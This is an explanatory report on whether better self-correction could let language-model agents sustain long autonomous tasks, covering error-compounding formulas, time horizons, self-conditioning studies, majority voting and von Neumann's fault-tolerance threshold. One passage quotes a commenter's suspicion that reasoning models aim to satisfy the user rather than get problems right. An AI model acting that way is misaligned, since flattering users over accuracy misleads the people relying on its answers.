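# Whether a Small Capability Step, Such as Better Text Correction, Could Unlock Autonomous AI

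## The claim and what it assumes

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do AI agents, which use a computer, write software and carry out errands with some independence. Agents fail more often as their tasks get longer, and AI forecasters disagree about why. Some think the models already have most of the knowledge and skill needed for long, independent work and mainly lack reliability. On that view, a modest improvement, such as getting better at finding and fixing mistakes in their own text, could let models use much more of the ability they already have. Forecasters who agree will expect highly autonomous systems sooner than those who think several major advances are still needed.

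### From next-word prediction to an agent

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The essay *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* compares this process to a phone's autocomplete. It adds that developers train a model once, at great expense, and then run it cheaply many times, and that the model generally does not learn from those runs.

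Unlike a human writer, a model using this procedure cannot go back and delete a mistake; it can only add more text. If it puts a wrong figure in the second paragraph, that figure stays in the text from which it predicts everything later, and later sentences may well build on it. Reasoning models can partly overcome this limit. Developers train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results) to write out long working before they answer. If a model detects a mistake in that working, it can write that the earlier line was wrong and start again from there.

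To act in the world, a model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, sketched one when the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no memory of past conversations and pursued no goals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly human breadth.) In his design, the software gives the model a situation and a goal and prompts it to list possible actions. It then prompts the model for the probable results of each, simulates many sequences of actions this way, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The model breaks that action into smaller ones and translates them into code or keystrokes. The results come back as text, which the model summarizes to serve as memory. Current agents are often simpler, with a model that chooses an action, sees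 the result and chooses again. But as in Gao's sketch, the model writes the plan, the notes and the commands as text, so a model that corrected text better might do every part of the job better.

Researchers usually measure agents by their time horizon, a metric popularised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They time skilled people on tasks of many lengths and record how often the agent succeeds. They then fit a curve of success rate against human time and find the task length at which it crosses a chosen rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or a day. Half is a low success rate for work that nobody checks, and the same agent's horizon at 80% success will be shorter. A related measure, horizon length, is the number of steps a model can complete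 at a stated success rate, regardless of how long they would take a person.

### Three kinds of text correction

"Text correction" covers at least three activities, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

Proofreading means finding mistakes in a finished text that someone else wrote. Most of the mistakes are local, meaning that most of the evidence for them is in the same sentence. Early in training, language models learn much of what proofreading requires. A passage in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, a collection of writings on neural networks, describes models learning letter frequencies first, then spelling and formatting, then associations between words, and only much later skills such as keeping pronouns consistent. The later skills are hard to learn because the model's remaining errors are rare and the text that would reveal them is increasingly far away.

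Revising its own draft is harder for a model. It has to treat text it just wrote as possibly wrong, and it usually has to check that text using only the knowledge that led to the mistake.

The third activity is repairing mistakes partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new system and misreads a date format at step 12. At step 90, the monthly totals look odd. The agent must suspect its own earlier work, trace the totals back to the dates, convert the records again, decide which later steps relied on them, and rewrite its plan. Each of these operations changes some text, but the hard part is diagnosing the error. If the agent has already emailed invoices to customers, editing text won't undo that.

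The claim about autonomous AI depends mostly on an agent's ability to find errors in its earlier steps, to some extent on revising drafts, and hardly at all on proofreading. "Better text correction" sounds like a small step because it brings to mind a better spelling checker. Finding a faulty assumption 78 steps back is a much larger achievement, and that ability may be most of what people mean by competence at long work.

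### Autonomous and intelligent

In this report, an autonomous system is one that works for a long time without help, and an intelligent system is one that solves kinds of problems it has not seen before. A system can have either property without the other. A payroll program runs for years without help but can't solve new kinds of problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced a proof of an asymptotic version of Paul Erdős's conjecture on primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another). A specialist who had worked on the problem for years found the proof surprising. This is strong evidence that the model is intelligent in this sense, but it gives little indication of whether the model could run a research project for a month.

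Autonomy is also easy to overstate, because people can help before the work starts. Google described an operating system that a few dozen agents built from a single prompt, for about $900 in fees. Google also disclosed that the prompt ended up many thousands of lines long. It is hard to tell how much of the thinking people had already done without knowing who wrote those lines and how many attempts it took.

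Better text correction affects autonomy more directly than intelligence. It could keep an agent on course through a thousand familiar steps without giving the model any new ideas. But long tasks tend to involve something unfamiliar eventually, so an agent autonomous enough to be generally useful would also need a fair amount of intelligence.

### The argument in four premises

Put as strictly as its supporters would probably allow, the argument runs:

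1. Agents fail at long tasks mainly because small errors accumulate.
2. Good enough correction stops the accumulation.
3. A modest improvement would make present models good enough at correction.
4. The other abilities that autonomous work takes are already present.

It follows that a small step could release broad autonomous behaviour.

The first premise is appealing because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. A rival explanation is that longer tasks are more likely to include something the agent does not know how to do at all. Both explanations predict that success falls as tasks get longer, so that decline alone cannot show which is right. They differ on the remedy, because rechecking can help an agent that slipped, but an agent that never understood the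 problem will recheck its work and see nothing wrong.

The second premise holds only if an agent removes errors faster than its work adds them, and if its corrections do little damage. An agent can do damage, for example, by "fixing" code that was already correct.

The third premise is that the required improvement in correction is small. Someone could accept that errors accumulate and that correction would stop them, but still think that reaching the required level would take years of hard research. That would leave only the ordinary forecast that agents will improve if people work on them.

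The argument needs the fourth premise to get from longer tasks to *broad* autonomy. The premise is that no other ability would limit performance as soon as correction stopped doing so. If memory or judgement fails at the two-day mark, agents with perfect correction would still be limited to two-day tasks. A false fourth premise would damage the argument less than a false premise elsewhere. If the first three were true, agents would still get much better at long jobs made of steps they can already do, such as some kinds of programming, but they would not become general workers.

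### Who has argued it

Hardly anyone has defended all four premises together. The argument has come together from several writers who each held part of it.

Geoffrey Irving gave an early version of the second premise in a blog post, *Increasingly bizarre typos?*. Irving led safety and alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind (*Why I joined AISI*), then became research director and later chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (*Reflections on AISI*). 80,000 Hours now introduces him as cofounder of Resolution, a research group working on the alignment of superintelligence. The typos post is undated, but it mentions the pictures from Google's Deep Dream, which had been released some weeks before 23 July 2015, according to an email Ochshorn wrote that day (*Dreams / EFF25*). Irving therefore wrote the post no earlier than the summer of 2015. His examples are image generators and human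 beings, and he does not mention language models.

Irving starts from his own typos and observes that people err at every scale: they misspell words, skip words, write whole programs on faulty assumptions and hold mistaken political views for decades. When errors are frequent, a long train of thought decays into noise within a few steps. He says the most important fact about error correction is that "a reasonably small amount of error correction is the same as an infinite amount", or almost the same. His example is a transistor that errs 10% of the time. It may take quite a few extra transistors to bring the rate down to 1% and then to 0.1%, but from there each added copy of the correcting circuit cuts the rate exponentially. John von Neumann proved a similar result for classical computers, and Aharonov did so for quantum computers in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*,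 given an error rate below a constant threshold. Irving thinks humans fall short of the threshold in many areas because evolution left their error correction uneven. A "self-designed AI", in his view, would have no reason to stop short and could make practically no errors whenever it wanted to.

Irving saw two difficulties. First, it is unclear what counts as an error in fuzzy, human-style thinking, and defining "error" in general would amount to specifying AI formally. He answers that recognising a bad thought is often much easier than having a good one, and that correction can work wherever this is true. He bases this on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. Second, loose association between ideas is a source of creativity, and strict correction might kill it. He suggests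 that a mind should work near the threshold and then go back over the same thought more rigorously when a decision is important.

The post supports the third premise less than its most quotable line suggests. "Small" in that line refers to the extra machinery a system needs once its parts are good enough. Making the parts good enough is a separate problem, and in the transistor example it takes the first big effort. Irving was also writing about an AI that designs itself, which presumably already has many abilities.

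Gao's 2020 essay makes a similar argument but names a different missing piece. He thought that a scaffold could supply goals, memory and action, and that GPT-3 fell short because it "just isn't good enough at world modelling", meaning predicting what would happen in the world. He expected larger models to do better, but called this his biggest assumption and the most likely to be wrong. *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, an essay by the blogger Philosophy Bear from around the end of 2022, argues that a model with GPT-3's fluency and the question-answering skill of Google's PaLM would lack only continuous learning, the ability to keep adding to long-term memory after training. One commenter objected that a person with amnesia is still generally intelligent. Another thought the largest gap was agency, since these models did not decide what to do next. A third replied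 that a model in constant contact with people would be acting all the time anyway.

Each of these people found something different missing from the language models of 2020 to 2022: world modelling, continuous learning or agency. That is a reason for some caution about the fourth premise, which amounts to the claim that correction is the only ability still missing. More recent models are far better, so the premise may be closer to the truth now than it would have been then. But an ability can easily look complete when nobody has yet tested it hard.

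A comment in the forum discussion of *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief* (2025), an essay on another subject, comes closest to the claim as it now stands. The commenter argued that language models have plenty of creativity but are unreliable. In the commenter's view, they cannot dependably compose, verify and backtrack, and their "fuzzy error correction" is weaker than a human's, at least on some scales, so they make too many errors on long tasks. As evidence of their creativity, the commenter said that GPT-4 had correctly explained 200 lines of unusual code with the comments removed, and had recombined graphics programs whose output it could not see. The other participant asked whether these tasks were simply easy or already in the training data, and would not call the results strokes of genius.

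Two further remarks by the same commenter suggest that a small fix might not be enough. The first was that repeating the graphics experiment, in the hope of evolving ever more interesting programs, quickly led to a standstill. That looks more like a shortage of new ideas than a build-up of mistakes, although one person's trials with an early model prove little. The commenter also suspected that the problem was closer to one of upbringing than of technique, because reasoning models seemed to be working out how to satisfy the user, whereas a good mathematician just tries to get the problem right. If so, the remedy might be a change in what developers reward, and it is unclear whether that would be a small change.

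### Small, large and sudden

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, popularized a broader version of the idea in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length forecast. Alongside growth in computing power and better algorithms, he counted gains from "unhobbling", the removal of obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it has. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Other critics objected that unhobbling, unlike computing power, can't be counted in orders of magnitude. The third premise also lacks a clear unit, since "modest" could refer to several quantities.

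One candidate is the model's average error in predicting text. Gao argued that small reductions in this error can matter enormously, because most of it comes from grammar and spelling and very little from logic. As a rough illustration, he supposed that stringing words together by simple statistics covers half the distance to perfect prediction, and that grammar, staying on topic and logical consistency, in that order, each cover half of what then remains. On those numbers, going from rambling text to logical text covers about 6% of the distance.

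Gao also offered a formula. Suppose a person must generate N samples from a model, each L tokens long, to find one that is good enough. Choosing one out of N supplies log₂(N) bits of information, so the model would have to improve by roughly log₂(N)/L bits per token to write at that level unaided. With eight samples of 500 tokens each, this comes to 3/500, or only 0.006 bits per token. This supports the claim, because a model whose best attempt in eight is good may be very close, by this measure, to one that is good every time. It does not show that the remaining improvement is easy to get, or that an average gain of 0.006 bits would fall on the few tokens where the text goes wrong. Also, a person chose the best sample in Gao's example, and the model is supposed to lack that skill.

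Whether a step counts as small also depends on whose costs are counted. The reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models added about 1% to the cost of training them. If most of their headline results also took 30 times as much computation per answer, as one analysis supposed, then the change was small for the developer's training budget but very large for anyone paying to run the model. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland drew attention to how simple the method could be. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggested that it might be enough to let a model guess, check the answers and reinforce what worked. A version with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics benchmarks. From this he inferred a "large parameter overhang", meaning that models had far more room for such skill than anyone had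 used. This is probably the best precedent for a simple change with a large effect. However, the small model was distilled, or trained on the output of the much larger R1, so the result shows that a small model has room for the skill but not whether the skill was already there before distillation. Much office work, unlike mathematics, also lacks answers that a program can check.

A large change in what a model can do also need not happen suddenly. Developers might find an easy fix in an afternoon, then need years to make it work in each field. Or correction might improve slowly over a decade and pass the critical level in programming long before it did in law. Commenters who broadly agreed with Philosophy Bear that little was missing from language models disagreed about the pace. One believed that AI was about to cross a threshold beyond which systems would improve themselves at an accelerating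 rate, while another expected continuous progress with no major break in either direction.

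## How small errors limit the length of a task

The first premise is that agents fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate. In a simple mathematical model of this, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the task.

The agent then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability p^n. The horizon length at a success rate s is the n for which p^n = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon is ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

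| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

The last column is the relevant one for work that nobody checks. An agent that errs once in a thousand steps has a long horizon at 50% success, but a horizon of only about ten steps at 99%.

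Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes its horizon ten times longer. The gain is less than one percentage point, but it cuts errors tenfold, from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000. When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it grows only in proportion to the cut in errors, and halving the errors doubles it. The third premise depends on whether a tenfold cut is easy or takes a decade, which this formula doesn't show.

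The formula also contains no threshold. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point to the sharp growth in horizon once accuracy passes about 80%. The curve does steepen on a graph of horizon against accuracy, but halving the error rate has about the same proportional effect at 80% accuracy as at 99.8%. Going from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the horizon, from 3 steps to 7, and so does going from 99.8% to 99.9%, from 346 steps to 693. The threshold Irving described depends on repair, which this model rules out.

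If the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling, its accuracy per step might go from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. Someone who looked only at tests of single steps would see the gains shrink and might conclude that progress was stalling, even though the length of feasible tasks was growing exponentially. The paper's title refers to this effect.

The number of steps an agent can complete also depends on what counts as a step. If we treat ten steps at 99% accuracy as one big step, its accuracy is about 90% and the horizon is about seven big steps, which is the same amount of work. A claim that an agent is "99% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the step. Other researchers have fitted a constant hazard rate, which is the same assumption, to agents' results on real tasks, or used the formula to explain apparent jumps in benchmark scores.

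### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has applied the formula to tokens to argue that language models are a dead end. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concludes that models that write token by token "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In his view, better training can reduce e but can't eliminate it.

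Reasoning models often reach a right answer after writing 20,000 tokens of working. If e, the chance of an error in each token, were one in a thousand, the argument implies that they would practically never do so, and that even a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. Either e is far smaller than that, or some of the argument's assumptions are wrong.

LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it writes, because its training data pulls it back towards the truth. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors in trained systems, especially those with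 a program checking their output, are really independent and impossible to recover from. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made the narrower point that a model's text may drift away from anything in its training data and still be coherent and true.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tokens hardly affect whether an answer is correct. A wrong synonym does no harm, but a missing "not" can reverse the answer. The paper cites earlier measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context, and calls these "key tokens". If an answer of n tokens contains k key tokens with error rate a, and the remaining tokens have a much lower error rate b, the probability of a correct answer is about (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k).

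The chance that a long answer is right can depend heavily on how many of its tokens could ruin it. If an error on any token ruins a 1,000-token answer, and each token has a 1% chance of error, the answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. If only 90 of those tokens could ruin it, again at 1% each, the chance is about 40%.

If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, success still decays exponentially, but eleven times more slowly. It avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. They concede that nobody has measured k, a and b together on one benchmark, so they have no fitted curve.

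The reply is fairly strong against LeCun's version of the argument, which concerns tokens, but weaker when the argument is applied to agents, because an agent's steps are already something like key decisions. An agent moving 500 records to a new system has to get each one right, and with twice as many records it has twice as many chances to make a mistake.

If errors are not independent, long tasks can also be harder than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell faster than predicted beyond a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items. Tasks of that length contain far less text than the models can take in, so a lack of room does not explain the drop. The proposed explanation is that an error in one place makes errors elsewhere more likely.

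Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace such mistakes to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention add up until the model produces a wrong token. They derived a formula for accuracy with only two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and a count of plausible wrong tokens. The formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. This gives the first premise some support, because it attributes failure on long repetitive tasks to accumulated noise rather than to the collapse of reasoning that other researchers had seen.

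LeCun was still presenting the "doomed" claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he made his case on other grounds. He said that a pure language model does not search for a solution or plan by predicting the results of its actions. Systems that generate many answers and pick the best do search, he said, but in a very primitive way. He wants models that learn abstract representations of the world and make predictions using those representations. This is mostly an objection to the fourth premise, and it resembles Gao's view that GPT-3 fell short at world modelling. If LeCun is right, an agent that made no small errors would still lack something it needs.

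### A long task with nothing difficult in it

Sinha and colleagues tried to separate execution from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any working. The words they named served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

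The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, over 100 runs each. First-turn accuracy was a poor guide to later accuracy. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a 15-step horizon corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%, and a model that stayed at 99% would have lasted 69 turns.

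Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. Models were almost perfect when tested only on looking up numbers or only on adding two numbers, so testing each of these skills alone would have missed the problem. They did worse when they had to maintain a total, and worse again when they had to look up numbers at the same time.

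### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes a constant p, but accuracy fell from turn to turn as the models made new mistakes at a growing rate. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so the fall was not just the result of an early mistake being carried into later totals.

One possible cause of the decline was the length of the conversation, since models often do worse when given more text. Another was that the models had begun to imitate their own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers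 added more errors to the history, an effect they named self-conditioning.

A likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as the researchers added errors to their history, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when that history was correct.

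Self-conditioning makes early correction more valuable than the formula suggests, because removing a mistake also removes a cause of later ones. Even hiding earlier mistakes helped a Gemma3 model, which lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns. That works for a running sum, which requires only the latest total, but an agent without access to its earlier work would often lack information it needed.

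Telling the models to verify the previous total each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but they used up their space for text sooner and their performance collapsed. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers also helped only slightly.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to produce correct results more than plausible continuations. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The models may therefore have ignored the wrong answers without detecting any mistake. An agent that misread a date format at step 12 could not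 ignore its earlier work so easily, because it would have to redo every step since.

The researchers then measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn by finding the longest list of words, given all at once, that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past about six words. With reasoning, the longest lists were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with the 15-turn result, which used a 50% success rate and one word per turn.

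By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95%. The accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points, but GPT-5's horizon is five times as long. Here too, the better model made about a fifth as many errors. These are effective accuracies, which include the benefit of any slips a reasoning model catches before it answers.

Keeping a running sum is very different from office work, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers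 judged the cases by hand, and an agent that repeats a failed action may simply have found no better one.

### Newer models and other tasks

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The newer experiments test some of the study's conclusions, but they use other tasks, so they do not show how far a current model would get with the running sum.

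The finding that reasoning models escape their own errors does not seem to hold everywhere. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems after a history in which the model appeared to have already answered wrongly. All three did worse, by 37% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, but the researchers limited it to 2,048 tokens of thinking, and a higher limit might have helped. They also tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions, inserting the same randomly chosen wrong answer five times. Depending on the model, 65% to 94% of mistakes then repeated that answer.

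Pai and Xian (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download, to compute MD5, a standard scrambling function that turns text into a fixed-length code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and copy four large numbers accurately from one call to the next. A single mistake would make the final code wrong. If each step is 99% accurate, the formula gives a success rate of about 14%. On the main service they used, the model got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished, or 62%.

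Another 71 runs on that service never produced a code, some because the researchers aborted them during development. If all of those counted as failures, the success rate would be 20%, and the implied step accuracy would drop from about 99.8% to 99.2%. The result therefore shows that the model can complete the whole procedure, but not how reliably. The model also needed its earlier reasoning to stay available to it from turn to turn, and its success rate fell sharply when Pai and Xian removed that reasoning.

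The errors in those runs were not independent. Seven of the longer runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of 64, which none of the successful runs did. When the model copied a number wrongly, the rest of the calculation was wrong too.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined that kind of persistence in a small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. For each of the 400 records in a ledger, the model had to write a count, add two numbers and flag the record if it had already appeared. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 per 1,000 in the second, partly because the later duplicates were further from their originals. Using a single p for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

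Serval then added ten to one of the model's own counts. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a program restated the true count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The model could use a correct count when given one, but did not detect the error by itself.

Current frontier models still do worse as tasks lengthen, at least in some fields. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event mechanically sets off the next. On one group of tasks, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps, as did those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 inside the Claude Code scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less inside OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, so a model's horizon depends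 on the scaffold as well as the model. The benchmark does not isolate execution as the running sum does, so scores may have fallen because the longer worlds were harder to design.

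## When correction stops errors from accumulating

The second premise is that good enough correction stops errors from accumulating. An agent with no skill at finding errors can still correct them by attempting each step several times and taking a majority vote.

Suppose each attempt at a step is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts give the same answer, which is the worst case for voting. With one attempt per step, the agent's 50% horizon is only about seven steps. With three attempts, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. More attempts reduce the error rate much further.

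| Votes per step | Chance of a wrong majority | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 13 | about 1 in 10,000 | 91% | practically 0 |
| 27 | about 1 in 18 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

Each extra pair of votes cuts the chance of a wrong majority to roughly a third, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task a thousand times longer needs about twice as many votes per step. This arithmetic underlies Irving's remark, in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, that a reasonably small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount.

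How well voting works depends on how accurate each attempt is. If attempts were wrong 40% of the time, the 1,000-step task would need over 300 votes per step instead of 13. At 50%, no number of votes would help. Voting therefore has an accuracy threshold, but the threshold is lower when wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer then only has to be the most common one.

### A million steps without an error

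*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading reasoning models solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

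The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement. Software kept requesting answers for each move until one had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong far more often. The system made every move correctly.

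If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it will be the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). GPT-4.1 mini's shorter answers were wrong about once in a thousand times. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of making a million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Stopping at a set lead also takes fewer votes on average than holding a fixed number, because easy steps finish early. With attempts that are wrong 10% of the time, an average of ten votes per step would be enough for a million steps, compared with 27 in the table.

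The run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls in total. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, because few moves needed more. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that for a task of s steps, the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). They also estimated that GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper for the job than the other proprietary models they considered, including reasoning models.

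This is the best demonstration of the second premise so far. Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand steps has a 50% horizon of about 700 steps. A scaffold with voting raised that past a million without any improvement to the model. Voting had helped only slightly with the running sum that Sinha and colleagues tested. It probably helped more here because each Hanoi call started afresh, with no record of earlier mistakes to imitate.

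However, the researchers had already handled most of what makes long tasks hard. They put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. Beyond that, each call needed only a short description of the disks. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and they aimed only to test execution.

Small steps were essential too. Votes can be counted together only if the answers match, and two long answers rarely match exactly. By the researchers' formula, if a model gets 99% of steps right, giving each call 100 steps of a million-step task roughly doubles the cost, but giving each call 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 17,000. Checking whether two drafts of a contract agree is much harder than checking whether two calls proposed the same disk move, and an agent working on a legal dispute isn't given a list of every small step.

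Meyerson and colleagues suggest that models could judge whether two answers are equivalent and could also vote on how to divide up a task. They report promising early results with such a system on multiplying large numbers. They also claim that current models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for superintelligent systems built this way. This claim is close to the fourth premise, and success on a puzzle with a known solution gives it little support.

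### When the corrector also makes mistakes

Ordinary software counted the votes in that experiment, and it almost never miscounts. When an agent reviews its own work, the corrector is unreliable too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician von Neumann studied machines in which any part can fail, including the parts that correct the others.

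Without correction, such a machine eventually loses whatever it stores. If it copies a bit (a 0 or a 1) repeatedly, with a 1% chance of flipping it each time, the bit has only about a 57% chance of being right after 100 copies. To counter this, von Neumann proposed keeping several copies of each bit and passing them through majority gates. A three-way majority gate reads three copies of a bit and outputs the value that at least two of them share. With probability e, the gate malfunctions and outputs the opposite value.

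Suppose each incoming copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which simplifies to 3x² − 2x³. The output is wrong if a working gate reads a wrong majority or a malfunctioning gate reads a right one. Adding these two cases gives:

new error rate = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

After many layers of gates, the error rate settles at a value that another layer leaves unchanged. One such value is x = 1/2, at which the bit is no better than a coin toss. There are two others, x = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))), only if e is below 1/6. In that case, the error rate settles at the smaller of these two, provided that fewer than half the copies were wrong at the start. If e is above 1/6, the error rate always drifts to 1/2 and the machine loses the information.

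The following table starts from perfect copies and shows the error rate after each number of layers.

| Layers of gates | Gates fail 10% of the time | Gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 42.1% |
| No limit | 14.6% | 50.0% |

This is a strict threshold, because a small change in e decides whether a machine can store information indefinitely. But a machine just below the threshold is still unreliable. When e is 0.16, the error rate of its stored bits settles at 38%. That rate falls to 31% when e is 0.15 and to about 1% when e is 0.01, so gradual improvements to the gates would make the stored bits gradually more reliable.

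The change is sharp only if the machine has a lot of redundancy, which requires a very large number of parts. Von Neumann proposed carrying each bit on a large bundle of wires and shuffling the wires between layers to keep their errors nearly independent. In a bundle of many thousands of wires, a clear majority still carry the right value when 38% are wrong. With big enough bundles, a machine just below the threshold can store a bit almost perfectly, while one just above it can't store a bit at all.

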